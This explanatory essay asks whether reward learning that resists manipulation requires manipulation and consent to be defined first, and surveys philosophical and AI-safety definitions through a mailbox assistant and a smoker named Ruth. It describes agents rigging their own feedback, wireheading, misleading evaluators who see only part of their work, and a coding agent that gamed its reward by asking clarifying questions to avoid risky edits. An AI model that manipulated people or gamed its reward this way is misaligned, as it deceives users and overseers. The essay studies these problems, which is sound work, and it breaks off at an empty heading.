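# Does manipulation-resistant reward learning need manipulation and consent to be defined first?

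## Why an agent that learns from people may try to influence them

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers its goal from human choices, ratings, corrections or answers, so programmers don't have to write the goal by hand. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots. With any of these methods, if a system's score depends on what people say or want, the system can raise its score by changing what they say or want.

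Some AI safety researchers hold that designers must define manipulation and consent before reward learning can resist the agent's influence (the definition-first view). Others expect to manage without such definitions by teaching the system from examples, keeping it open to correction, removing its incentive to influence people, or having people monitor it.

### Learning a goal from answers

Most useful work doesn't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts Atari games, which do, with answering emails or running a business, where nobody has a ready-made measure of success. Programmers can write a substitute by hand, but Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a cycle that tends to follow. The agent finds a simple behaviour that scores highly but isn't what the user meant, the user adds requirements,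 and the agent finds another such behaviour.

So designers ask people instead. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a person first demonstrates the task, then compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to what they intended. An algorithm uses the demonstrations and choices to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour, and the agent trains to get high numbers from it. To infer what people want from what they choose, the algorithm usually assumes that each clip has a total reward and that the chance of a person choosing clip A over clip B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's total minus B's. If the totals are 3 and 1, the person should pick A about 88% of the time. The algorithm uses this formula to estimate the totals from the person's choices.

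Suppose an assistant manages someone's mailbox and has to ask before it deletes anything. Its designers give it 1 point for a yes and 0 for a no, reasonably assuming that a yes means the person wants the messages deleted. It finds 4,000 old messages and can ask about them in three ways (the percentages here are invented). If it asks plainly whether to delete 4,000 messages, some of them about taxes, the person agrees 40% of the time. If it adds, truthfully, that the mailbox is nearly full and new mail will soon bounce, the person agrees 70% of the time. If it only asks whether to "tidy up", the person agrees 95% of the time.

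The expected scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95. Training shifts the assistant towards the vague question because it scored best, even though nobody programmed the assistant to mislead. The warning about bouncing mail also raised the score, but by telling the person something they would want to know. The points record only that the person said yes, not the reason.

Assistants that ask permission are already in everyday use. Users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which suggests that manual review can become habitual. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure isn't evidence of manipulation, but it does make approval a rather weak signal of what users want.

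Rewarding an agent for asking before it acts does not always prevent this, as a reader's comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* shows with an example. An agent is deciding whether to give a person heroin, and asking always earns 2 points more than acting unasked. If the agent gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving was worth 5 points and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking 1. Asking is worth more under either conclusion, but an agent that can predict its own conclusions compares 5 points for giving with 1 point for asking, so it gives the drug without asking. According to the reply under the comment, the mistake is to treat the human's answer as a fact that the AI discovers, when the AI's own actions help to produce it.

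### Stored answers and live ones

That fault depends on when the learning happens. Suppose the mailbox designers collected ten thousand answers last year, fitted a reward function to them and froze it. The assistant cannot change those answers now. It can still exploit mistakes in them, but it cannot add new ones. For example, if people approved vague questions too readily, it will ask vague questions.

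Armstrong and colleagues point out that learning a reward function and optimising for it usually happen in separate stages. They study what happens when an agent does both at once and the human's feedback becomes "an optimisation *target*". They call a learning process riggable if the agent can push its expected result towards a goal it finds easier, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. In the Atari set-up, the agent cannot influence the demonstrations, which exist before training begins, but it may be able to influence the comparisons, which arrive during training.

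Some commercial systems now come close to learning live from their users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its Tab feature on users' reactions to the edits it suggests. Cursor assigns a reward to every action the model takes and adjusts the model to earn more reward. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. The most likely explanation is that the suggestions got better, but the accept rate can't show that by itself, for the same reason that the mailbox assistant's points can't.

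A case closer to the mailbox example involved Composer, the same company's coding agent. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it drew no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. This is decent evidence that a model trained on live responses will find the gaps in its scoring rule. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because Composer avoided a penalty and nothing in the account suggests that it changed anyone's mind.

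An agent has more opportunity to mislead people when they see only part of what it did. Scott Emmons, in AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), discusses a paper he wrote with Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell and Erik Jenner about evaluators with this limited view. They can only rate what they believe happened, so an agent can earn a good rating by making its work seem better without improving it.

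### Four words the dispute turns on

Influence, in the broad sense, is any effect, good or bad, that the system has on a person's beliefs, preferences or feedback. These can change separately. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing interfaces so that their feedback better fits the algorithm's assumptions, without changing their underlying reward function. Few people would object to this kind of influence.

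Manipulation is illegitimate influence, while counsel is legitimate influence, such as giving true information, reasons or advice. Consent is a person's valid permission for an action or an influence. These definitions depend on the words "illegitimate" and "valid", and people disagree about what those words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion but have no agreed test for it. It also reports a common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. On that view, the mailbox owner who agreed to some tidying may not have consented to losing the tax correspondence, although the assistant has a point.

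A person's agreement can also stop reflecting what they want. *Consent across power differentials* considers how a powerful party could secure the consent of a much weaker one, and finds it too simple to inform the weaker party once and then get its agreement. The weaker party also needs recourse, and room to realise things later and change its mind. A score that is final once the person agrees leaves out both.

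### The definition-first argument

The case for defining manipulation and consent first is scattered across papers, forum posts and the comments under them. The version below is a reconstruction. None of the cited writers put it in this form, and some would reject its conclusion.

1. If an agent can affect the feedback it learns from, that feedback becomes a target.
2. A ban on all influence would ban help as well, so designers need a line between manipulation and counsel.
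3. If the agent learns the line from feedback it can affect, it can move the line too.
4. So designers must fix the line beforehand.
5. To fix the line, they must define manipulation and consent.

Step 1 is the best supported. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. The bot can earn reward by telling users the password. ("Wireheading" means getting the reward signal without the thing it was supposed to stand for.) *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues more generally that an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and that no observation can refute this. Both arguments are about what an agent would have reason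 to do if it were capable enough. They don't establish how often present-day training produces such behaviour, which is an empirical question.

Step 2 relies on influence being ordinary. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most work on influence incentives has focused on removing them all, yet some changes in what people want may be legitimate. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* adds that even straightforwardly true information can change what a person wants, so a penalty on every such change could penalize the AI for telling people the truth. Making the AI indifferent to what people end up believing doesn't help either, because explaining something new and counterintuitive requires caring whether the listener understands it. The post's author thinks people will badly need such explanations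 from advanced AI.

Truthfulness doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate influence. *How much can value learning be disentangled* observes that a well-meaning explainer simplifies, leaves things out and stresses whatever helps, and that a clever manipulator does the same. A commenter there gives the example of a gambler who believes that one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so the gambler overestimates both machines but still picks the better one. Someone then shows the gambler a long run of honest results from the better machine. The gambler's estimate for that machine falls to 2/3, the estimate for the other stays at 1, and the gambler switches to the worse machine. The information was all true and made the gambler's beliefs more accurate, but the commenter would call this manipulation if it was deliberate.

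Another commenter objected that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. The reply was that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so the judgement depends on values as well as facts. That seems right, but it shows only that the line is open to dispute at the edges, which is true of many usable lines.

*When the AI closes a door it opens a window* gives the clearest example of step 3. A person in a room values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The AI can suggest either, or it can suggest a video about mountain climbing, which will make the person long for fresh air and value the open window at 4. It can also suggest looking up the local pollution, which will frighten the person into valuing the closed window at 3. The video gives the highest expected reward. The person then opens the window and sincerely endorses the result, so feedback collected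 afterwards would probably not show that the AI had done anything wrong.

The post argues that the AI could recognize the video as manipulative, however obvious that seems to us, only if it had a theory of human error. Under a theory in which people never err, each new preference is as good as the last and manipulation doesn't exist. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* describes a slower version of the problem, in which an AI learns good and bad from human judgement and gradually shifts that judgement. The discussion is about future AI with brain-like motivation, and its author declines to comment on language models.

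These cases show that the line can move, but not how far or how fast. That must depend on how much contact the agent has with the people who draw it. Step 4 is therefore stronger than step 3 justifies. If the problem is that the agent can influence where the line is drawn, the line has to be kept out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't have to be finished in advance. For example, a panel of judges who never deal with the agent could keep revising the line for years.

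### What would count as a definition

Step 5 can mean at least three things. The strictest is a formal specification, a formula that a program can evaluate. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* describes one stopgap from Max Harms, a researcher on corrigibility, which penalises the difference between the person's values and what they would have been under the null policy, where the AI does nothing. This formula is precise but measures the wrong thing, since it would discourage the AI from talking about the history of philosophy. Harms himself says it seems like a bad choice.

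In a looser sense, defining manipulation and consent means agreeing on an account of them in words, as medical ethics has done for informed consent. People can apply such an account and argue over hard cases. A machine can't compute it directly, so someone or something has to interpret it.

In the loosest form of definition, designers label many messages as manipulation or counsel, train a classifier on them, then freeze it and use it as the test. Nobody has to be able to state the rule it applies. The agent can't change the classifier by persuading people, though it may still happen to find messages that the classifier gets wrong.

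How much the definition-first view claims depends on which of these its supporters mean. Step 5 adds almost nothing to step 4 if a frozen classifier counts, but it adds a great deal if only a formula will do, and that formula may not exist. *How much can value learning be disentangled* expresses growing doubt that manipulation can be usefully specified separately from the rest of human values. A commenter answers that the post only shows naive attempts failing, and that it remains plausible that a specification exists. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* ends with a guess that there is no exact concept to find, or none of practical use for alignment. If that guess were right and all five steps were sound, reward learning would need something that nobody can supply.

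The main alternatives each reject a particular step.

Conservatism covers designs that limit or remove the agent's reason to influence people, or make it defer when unsure, without distinguishing good influence from bad. Some of these designs avoid step 1 by removing the path from the agent's actions to what it learns. Others drop the second half of step 2, giving up some of the agent's help so that no line between good and bad influence is needed. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* tentatively suggests a similar measure, that people's final values shouldn't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

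Oversight means that people, often with help from other AI systems, judge the agent's behaviour during training or use. Those who rely on oversight deny that step 3 is fatal, because overseers can notice when a line is moving and move it back.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. Koen Holtman distinguishes two kinds, one concerned with an off button and the other with accepting corrective feedback. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describes a research agenda in which Harms would train an AI with deference to human control as its sole objective. Supporters of corrigibility deny step 4, since a line that people can always correct needn't be right at the start. But the definition of corrigibility includes the word "manipulating", so they may face the same question within their own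 proposal.

A learned concept is a category that a model picks up from text or labelled examples, without an explicit definition. People who would rely on a learned concept reject the stricter readings of step 5. If they freeze the concept before the agent starts learning, they recommend the same thing as the loosest definition-first camp. If they keep updating the concept using what the agent learns from the people it talks to, they need an answer to step 3.

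## Conceptual analysis: attempts to define manipulation and consent

The definition-first view works only if someone can define manipulation and consent. Philosophers have proposed accounts of manipulation since at least the 1970s, and AI researchers have adapted some of them for machines. The usual method is to propose a definition and then look for a case where applying it leads to a judgment most people would reject. One good counterexample can refute a definition, but this method cannot show how often AI systems manipulate people.

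### Four messages to a smoker

Suppose a health assistant earns a point whenever a user books a medical check. Ruth has smoked for thirty years and keeps putting off a lung scan that her doctor recommended. The assistant has four ways to get her to book:

- A true but upsetting fact: it tells her how common lung cancer is among people who have smoked as much as she has.
- An emotional appeal: it shows her a photograph of a diseased lung.
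- Flattery: it tells her that a woman as sensible as she is would never leave this undone.
- Coaching that she asked for: Ruth has told it to pester her every morning and make her feel guilty until she books, and it does.

Most people would probably count the fact and the coaching as counsel and the flattery as mild manipulation, and disagree about the photograph, though this is a guess that experiments can check. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts by describing manipulation as getting someone to do something they weren't inclined to do. All four messages to Ruth fit that description, so a definition has to add a condition that separates manipulation from counsel.

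### Bypassed reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, such as nagging, guilt trips, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Noggle surveys three accounts, which Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) discuss in relation to AI in *Alignment of Language Agents*.

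On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation. The photograph probably does this, since it tells Ruth nothing she didn't know, yet Kenton and colleagues cite the objection that graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative. The account also excludes some cases of manipulation. For example, a politician might add biblical references to his speeches so that religious voters will think he is one of them. This works only if the voters reason, because they have to notice the references and infer that he shares their values.

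The trickery account treats manipulation as similar to lying, in that the manipulator induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. It rightly doesn't count the upsetting fact as manipulation, because Ruth ends up with a true belief and a reasonable worry. It does worse with charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work on someone who has made no mistake.

On the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes people for not doing what the manipulator wants. This covers emotional blackmail but leaves out most trickery. It also wrongly counts Ruth's coaching as manipulation even if she asked for it, because a morning of guilt is a penalty either way.

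*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential of the three but argues that it fails. In the version it discusses, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator *thinks* are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A sincere conspiracy theorist who talks a friend into the theory is therefore not a manipulator. That may be right for people, but the account is hard to apply to AI, because designers would have to work out what norms a system believes in before they could say whether it had manipulated anyone.

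Noggle's more recent definition avoids this. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he defends the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by causing a mistake in what someone thinks or feels, or in how they reason. On this account, the photograph corrects a mistake if Ruth was too calm about her risk and it frightens her about as much as the risk warrants, but it introduces one if it leaves her terrified of a small risk.

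To apply the Mistake Account, somebody has to know how frightened Ruth ought to be. The obvious standard for beliefs is truth, but much of the argument about desires and emotions is over what their standard should be. In the earlier example of the climbing video, a person who comes to long for fresh air hasn't got any fact wrong, so we need a theory of mistaken longing before we can use the account to condemn the video. The Mistake Account is probably the best short definition available, but designers who adopted it would still have most of the work to do.

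Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often wrong but not inherently wrong. If he is right, a definition of manipulation alone wouldn't tell designers what to forbid. They would also need an account of which manipulations are acceptable.

### Definitions written for AI systems

Kenton and colleagues combine the three accounts. They call a language agent's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, for any of three reasons: the message bypassed their rational deliberation, they adopted a faulty mental state, or they faced a penalty from the agent for not doing what it said.

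"Benefits the agent" means that the response improves the agent's score on its own objective. It's often hard to say what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator, but designers usually know the AI's objective. This condition separates manipulation from error, so a misleading remark that doesn't improve the agent's score is a mistake. The definition requires neither harm nor intent, the latter because nobody knows how to establish what a language model intends.

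Every booking benefits Ruth's assistant, so whether it manipulated her depends on the reasons for her response. Telling her the upsetting fact does not count as manipulation. The photograph does because it bypasses deliberation, and the coaching does because it involves a cost. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is broad because, from a security point of view, they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps the person. However, they see it as a drawback that moving stories, jokes and plot twists can also count as manipulation.

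That breadth is better suited to monitoring than to training. If a monitor flags the coaching, someone can check the log, see that Ruth asked for it and dismiss the flag. If training penalises everything the monitor flags, the assistant learns to refuse her requests for coaching.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on one definition.

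A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. The incentive exists if a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind. Such a path exists for all four of Ruth's messages, so researchers can't use the diagram to distinguish flattery from fact. A system may also have the incentive but never learn to act on it.

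Carroll and colleagues add that looking for incentives in the objective alone can be misleading. A language model may manipulate because it imitates manipulative text from the internet, so one has to look at the training data as well.

Requiring intent in a definition of manipulation would separate systems that influence people systematically from those that do so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. Under one test they describe, an action is intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better by its own standards. The test requires access to the system's expectations, which is hard to get with language models. But a definition without intent would count a harmful message as manipulation even if a system tried it only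 once while exploring at random.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they don't. This is the first criterion to classify Ruth's coaching correctly, because she knows about it and wants it. Flattery is harder to classify. If Ruth sees through the compliment, dislikes it and books anyway, it seems odd to say that the assistant coerced her. It is also unclear what she has to be aware of. She might know that the compliment is meant to make her book, but not how the assistant was trained or that it picked this compliment because it works on people like her.

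Harm is hard to use as the defining feature of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. If the scan is good for Ruth, then none of the four messages harms her overall, and a definition based on harm would make the flattery no more manipulative than the fact. Someone could answer that flattery harms her by bypassing her judgement, but then the definition depends on bypassed reason again. In less clear cases, people also disagree about which changes leave someone better off. Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to specify which changes in belief or preference are harmful to be politically fraught.

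None of these writers judged Ruth's case, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to it. "Yes" means the message counts as manipulation.

| Test | Upsetting fact | Photograph | Flattery | Requested coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed reason | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Trickery or mistake | No | If it exaggerates the danger | If it misleads her | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes |
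| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Covertness | No | If she misses its purpose | If she misses its purpose | No |
| Harm, if the scan helps her | No | No | No | No |

The accounts based on trickery and covertness come closest to ordinary judgement. Neither counts the coaching as manipulation, and under both, whether the photograph is manipulative depends on something people could reasonably dispute. They also suggest that flattery was judged manipulative too quickly, since open and sincere praise may be harmless.

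The column for the upsetting fact is less reassuring than it looks because, as with the gambler and the slot machines, a true message can still be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. Ruth's statistic and the crash reports are both true and upsetting, but the statistic gives her a fair idea of her risk, while the crash reports give the traveller a distorted one. A definition therefore needs a standard for selecting truths fairly, which has to specify which facts matter to this person for this decision.

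Some researchers have avoided these difficulties by classifying every intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would make a maths tutor manipulative for choosing exercises in the order that teaches best, because a tutor is meant to change what students believe. They also think a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

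### Is deception easier to define?

Deception looks easier to define, because it concerns beliefs, which can be true or false. Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals. Deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X isn't true. They add that withholding a signal can deceive. A white lie counts as deception, since people would want to know whether an AI's statements are true even when a false one would do them good.

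One can also argue the opposite, that manipulation is easier to specify than deception. Manipulation is about getting preferred outcomes, so designers could specify that the AI must not aim at certain outcomes, without needing a theory of the person. If nothing in the assistant's objective favours a booking, it has no reason to flatter Ruth into one. For deception, designers have to say whether a message made someone's beliefs more accurate, which takes a model of that person. A lie can even improve accuracy. Suppose Ruth halves every risk she is quoted. If the true figure is 10%, the honest answer leaves her believing 5%, and the false answer of 20% leaves her believing 10%.

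Testing behaviour instead of belief doesn't help much. Suppose one AI describes a scene to a person, the person repeats the description to a second AI, and designers score the two AIs on how well the second reconstructs the scene. The AIs can raise their score by getting the person to repeat the description more accurately, whatever the person believes, and they would raise it even more by replacing the person.

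Forbidding an aim is a real option that doesn't require a definition of manipulation. It removes one motive for flattering Ruth, but also the motive for telling her the statistic. If deception is a special case of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues hold, a simple rule about aims can't be a full definition of manipulation, because it leaves out the part that depends on what people believe.

### Consent, and the circle it creates

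Judging the coaching by covertness gave the right result because Ruth had agreed to it. A definition of manipulation based on covertness therefore needs an account of when agreement counts.

Accounts of informed consent in medicine usually list four conditions. The person must receive the relevant information (disclosure), grasp it (understanding), decide without somebody else controlling the decision (voluntariness), and be capable of making a decision of this kind (competence). If Ruth knows what the morning messages will be like, asks for them of her own accord and is in a fit state to choose, her consent meets all four.

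Voluntariness is the trouble, because of the common view that manipulation undermines consent. Put that together with what Carroll and colleagues say about assent, and the two concepts depend on each other:

1. An influence is manipulation only if the person has not validly consented to it.
2. Consent is valid only if nobody obtained it through manipulation.

Suppose the assistant, which earns a point per booking, tells Ruth that people with her strength of character do best with a firm coach, and Ruth then asks for coaching. Whether the coaching is manipulation depends on whether her consent was valid, which depends on whether the remark was manipulation. That in turn depends on whether she consented to the remark, and she didn't, because people don't normally ask permission to make a remark.

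A definition can refer to itself and still be useful, as many mathematical definitions are, provided that the chain stops somewhere. Here the chain can stop if designers specify some influences that are legitimate without prior consent, such as stating a relevant fact and its source, and some that are illegitimate regardless of consent, such as a threat. Every other influence then needs consent that traces back to the legitimate ones. If Ruth thought of the coaching herself, the chain is very short. If the assistant gave her the idea, its remark needs checking too, and it doesn't look like a statement of relevant fact.

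The circularity is most harmful when the AI prompts the request later used to excuse its influence. Designers could reduce the harm by recording who first suggested an influence and giving less weight to consent that the AI solicited. But they would still have to decide which influences belong in the starting set, and they can't use consent to decide that.

The law faces a human version of this problem. *Attacks on the mind and the legal limits of the seduction industry* (Byrne and Child, 2023) considers courses that claim to teach men how to "programme" women into sexual consent. It places these techniques between consent by hypnosis and consent by charm. Hardly anyone would accept the first as consent or outlaw the second, but lawyers can argue about a wide range of cases in between.

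Approval after the event doesn't settle whether an influence was manipulative either. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled loosely on the human brain, notes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person will be very happy to have been brainwashed. He therefore thinks people should judge an influence beforehand. But a commenter on his post points out that some people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. The commenter sees this kind of consent as a prediction that one's future self will find the changes beneficial, not as permission for whatever the therapist may go on to do.

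### Consenting to different values

The four conditions are harder to meet when the influence will change what a person cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that people can't understand until they have them and that also change their preferences. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Existing vampires all recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes. No amount of disclosure can give a human the understanding that the choice seems to require. The same problem arises when people decide whether to have a child.

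If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent to some of the largest changes an AI might make to them. That can't be a reason to forbid all such changes, because the same reasoning would make it irresponsible for anyone to become a parent. But it does mean that designers can't adopt medicine's conditions for informed consent unchanged.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should weight the values of their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the assistant offers Ruth a programme that will make her love solitude. (The numbers here are invented, and past selves are left out.) She now rates a sociable life at 6 and a solitary one at 2, but after the programme she would rate the solitary one at 9. If the later Ruth gets weight *w* and the present Ruth gets 1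 − *w*, the programme is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*. Declining is worth 6, because without the programme both selves would rate a sociable life at 6. So she should accept only if *w* is above 4/7, about 0.57. With equal weights, the programme is worth 5.5 and she should decline.

Now suppose the assistant can make the programme stronger, so that the later Ruth will rate solitude at 11. With equal weights, the total rises to 6.5 and she should accept. To get her to accept, an AI only has to convert her more thoroughly. Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own choices, so it isn't a flaw in the method that an AI could exploit it. But anyone who used it to define legitimate influence would need to give less weight to selves the AI had manufactured, and identifying those selves would require already knowing how to distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate.

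A proposal from the Alignment Research Center, which a commenter on Byrnes's post reconstructs with low confidence, handles this better. The AI considers all the actions it might take and the person's possible future selves after each one. It takes an action only if these selves, on the whole, approve of it. The commenter's example is an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. Most of the possible future selves never saw the advertisement. They can ask an honest AI what happens if the person sees it, and they hate the answer, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. On this approach, the converted Ruth's approval would count as only one among many.

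It is hard to decide which futures should count and how much. The commenter considers a person who could have one powerful experience that would shift their preferences one unit towards cats, and no experience that would shift them towards dogs. If the futures with and without that experience count equally, the person's preferences shift half a unit towards cats. If the experience is so strange that the futures containing it should count for less, the shift is smaller. Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice partly determines what the person will come to value.

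Another commenter proposes a test of legitimacy based on how people regard their own future opinions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle says that if you knew you would give some claim a probability of 80% tomorrow, you should give it 80% today. People rightly make exceptions for times when they expect to be drunk, forgetful or the victim of gaslighting. The commenter calls a change of opinion legitimate only when it respects the principle, and applies the same idea to preferences. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't think they should defer to the preferences it would give them. The commenter admits that this is convenient terminology and not a deep account. It still gives researchers a more concrete question to ask people, namely which of their possible future selves they would trust.

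### Byrnes's argument that there is no exact concept

Byrnes argues in his 2026 post that the right definition may not exist. He is looking for what another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, calls a "True Name", a concept precise enough that a system could pursue it however strongly and still produce what people meant by the word. Byrnes wants one because he expects a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have some strong desires about how the world turns out, and he worries that these will slowly wear down a vaguer wish to respect people.

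Byrnes begins with how people recognise minds. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach the mouth. In his account, people explain these unpredictable means and predictable ends by imagining an inner self that wants things, and they treat its wants as having no causes of their own. This is roughly the everyday idea of free will.

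What counts as manipulation then depends on where people think an action started. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back through Ahmed to Bob and see Ahmed as an instrument of Bob's will. If Bob tells the truth and Ahmed presses the button because he wants to, they trace the press back only to Ahmed.

But wants do have causes. Hunger depends partly on a hormone from an empty stomach, and people who learn this may feel a little controlled by the hormone. The more an observer knows about why someone wants something, the less natural it is to stop at that person when tracing the causes of what they do. A very capable AI would know so much about why people want things that it could predict Ruth's booking about as well when it told her a plain fact as when it flattered her. Both would look to it like ways of producing a booking. Byrnes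 concludes that the distinction becomes less coherent as the AI gets better at modelling people, which is when designers would need it most.

He adds that people choose which word to use based on whether they like the influence. Successful persuaders tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership, and he thinks an AI might likewise still want not to manipulate anyone while seeing its own behaviour as helpful advice.

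The argument about free will doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. Everyday ideas about physics are also partly wrong, but as Byrnes says, many of them correspond well enough to exact concepts in physics. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on his search for a replacement. Max Harms's null-policy measure penalises advice as well as manipulation. Another candidate defines an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. But a person brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips who then made clever plans to get them would still count as an agent. Game theory mostly takes people's final goals as given, so it is little help in analysing changes to them. Minimising the AI's impact doesn't work either, because good advice can have as large an impact as brainwashing.

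Those objections concern the concept of manipulation, but at least one of the others concerns Byrnes's own project. He considers defining counsel as influence that moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulation as influence that moves them away. He is unsure whether such reflection has a definite result, but he calls the idea worth considering. He sets it aside mainly because he doesn't know how to train a brain-like AGI to care about something so abstract. The difficulty of installing the definition in one kind of machine doesn't show that no definition exists.

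Byrnes presents his conclusion as his current guess. It rests on a plausible account of why the everyday concept is unreliable and on one researcher's failure to find a better one. This is decent evidence that a True Name won't be easy to find.

### Replies to Byrnes

Wentworth replied by arguing that a True Name probably exists. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into subproblems and passing each to another copy of the same problem-solving process. A copy working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over the copies working on others. A mind whose parts did this all the time couldn't carry out a complicated plan. Since capable minds do carry out complicated plans, their parts must have some way of not manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would tend to arrive at the same way. He admits that the argument doesn't indicate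 what that way is.

Byrnes doubts that minds have such parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting, focusing on one patch at a time while keeping the rest in mind. Someone drying a sweater to wear that evening still cares about looking nice, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Wentworth replies that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and that drying the sweater can take attention away from the rest of the evening. Another commenter thinks the point holds even if a mind does one thing at a time. A person who needs to buy food will consider setting a reminder, but won't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Something keeps the present self from manipulating the future self, and it would be useful to know what.

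Even if Wentworth is right about minds, it isn't clear that the solution would carry over to people. The parts of a mind serve a larger goal that already exists, so one part manipulates another when it interferes with the job that goal assigned. Ruth has no assigned job. She is partly working out what she wants, and the hard cases are those where the AI affects how she does that. Byrnes makes a similar point against a different proposal, that an AI could learn from its own case what it means to avoid manipulation. An AI that wants paperclips will protect that goal, but it isn't trying to discover what it wants, so it has no experience of the human problem.

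Other commenters said that researchers don't need an exact boundary because some cases are clear. Nobody thinks that threatening Ruth is counsel or that telling her the clinic's opening hours is manipulation. One commenter proposed telling the AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases so that the user can decide. For example, if an AI that favors pink ponies reports that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies look good, the user can tell it to stop.

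This is a sensible way to handle most conversations, and it doesn't depend on free will. A critic in the thread objected that a clever AI could influence whether the user asks the question, and could behave so that the honest answer sounds harmless. The reply was that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for such loopholes. The disagreement is therefore about whether training can produce that motive, which a definition can't settle. Clear cases are enough for an AI that is trying to stay away from the boundary, but not for one that gains by finding unclear cases.

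In a further reply, one commenter directly disputes the link with free will by describing deception using only preferences and beliefs. A person and an AI each have preferences. The AI says something false or partly true, which predictably gives the person incorrect beliefs, and the person acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. This description does not involve an uncaused will, and it closely resembles the definition that Kenton and colleagues had borrowed from research on animal signals five years earlier.

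Byrnes answered that he hadn't meant every example to involve free will explicitly. He wanted readers to accept that a True Name for manipulation might not exist. He said anyone can be confident that an exact description of a sock is possible, even if they can't give it, but he doesn't think people should have the same confidence about manipulation.

The commenter seems right that a large and important part of manipulation can be described without relying on bad metaphysics. To apply that description, designers still need to know what the person believes, as the example of Ruth halving every risk shows. The description also doesn't cover the gambler who was led to the worse slot machine by true results, if his beliefs became more accurate overall, or the person who wanted the window open because of a climbing video. So this reply supports defining deception now but leaves changes in values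 unresolved.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

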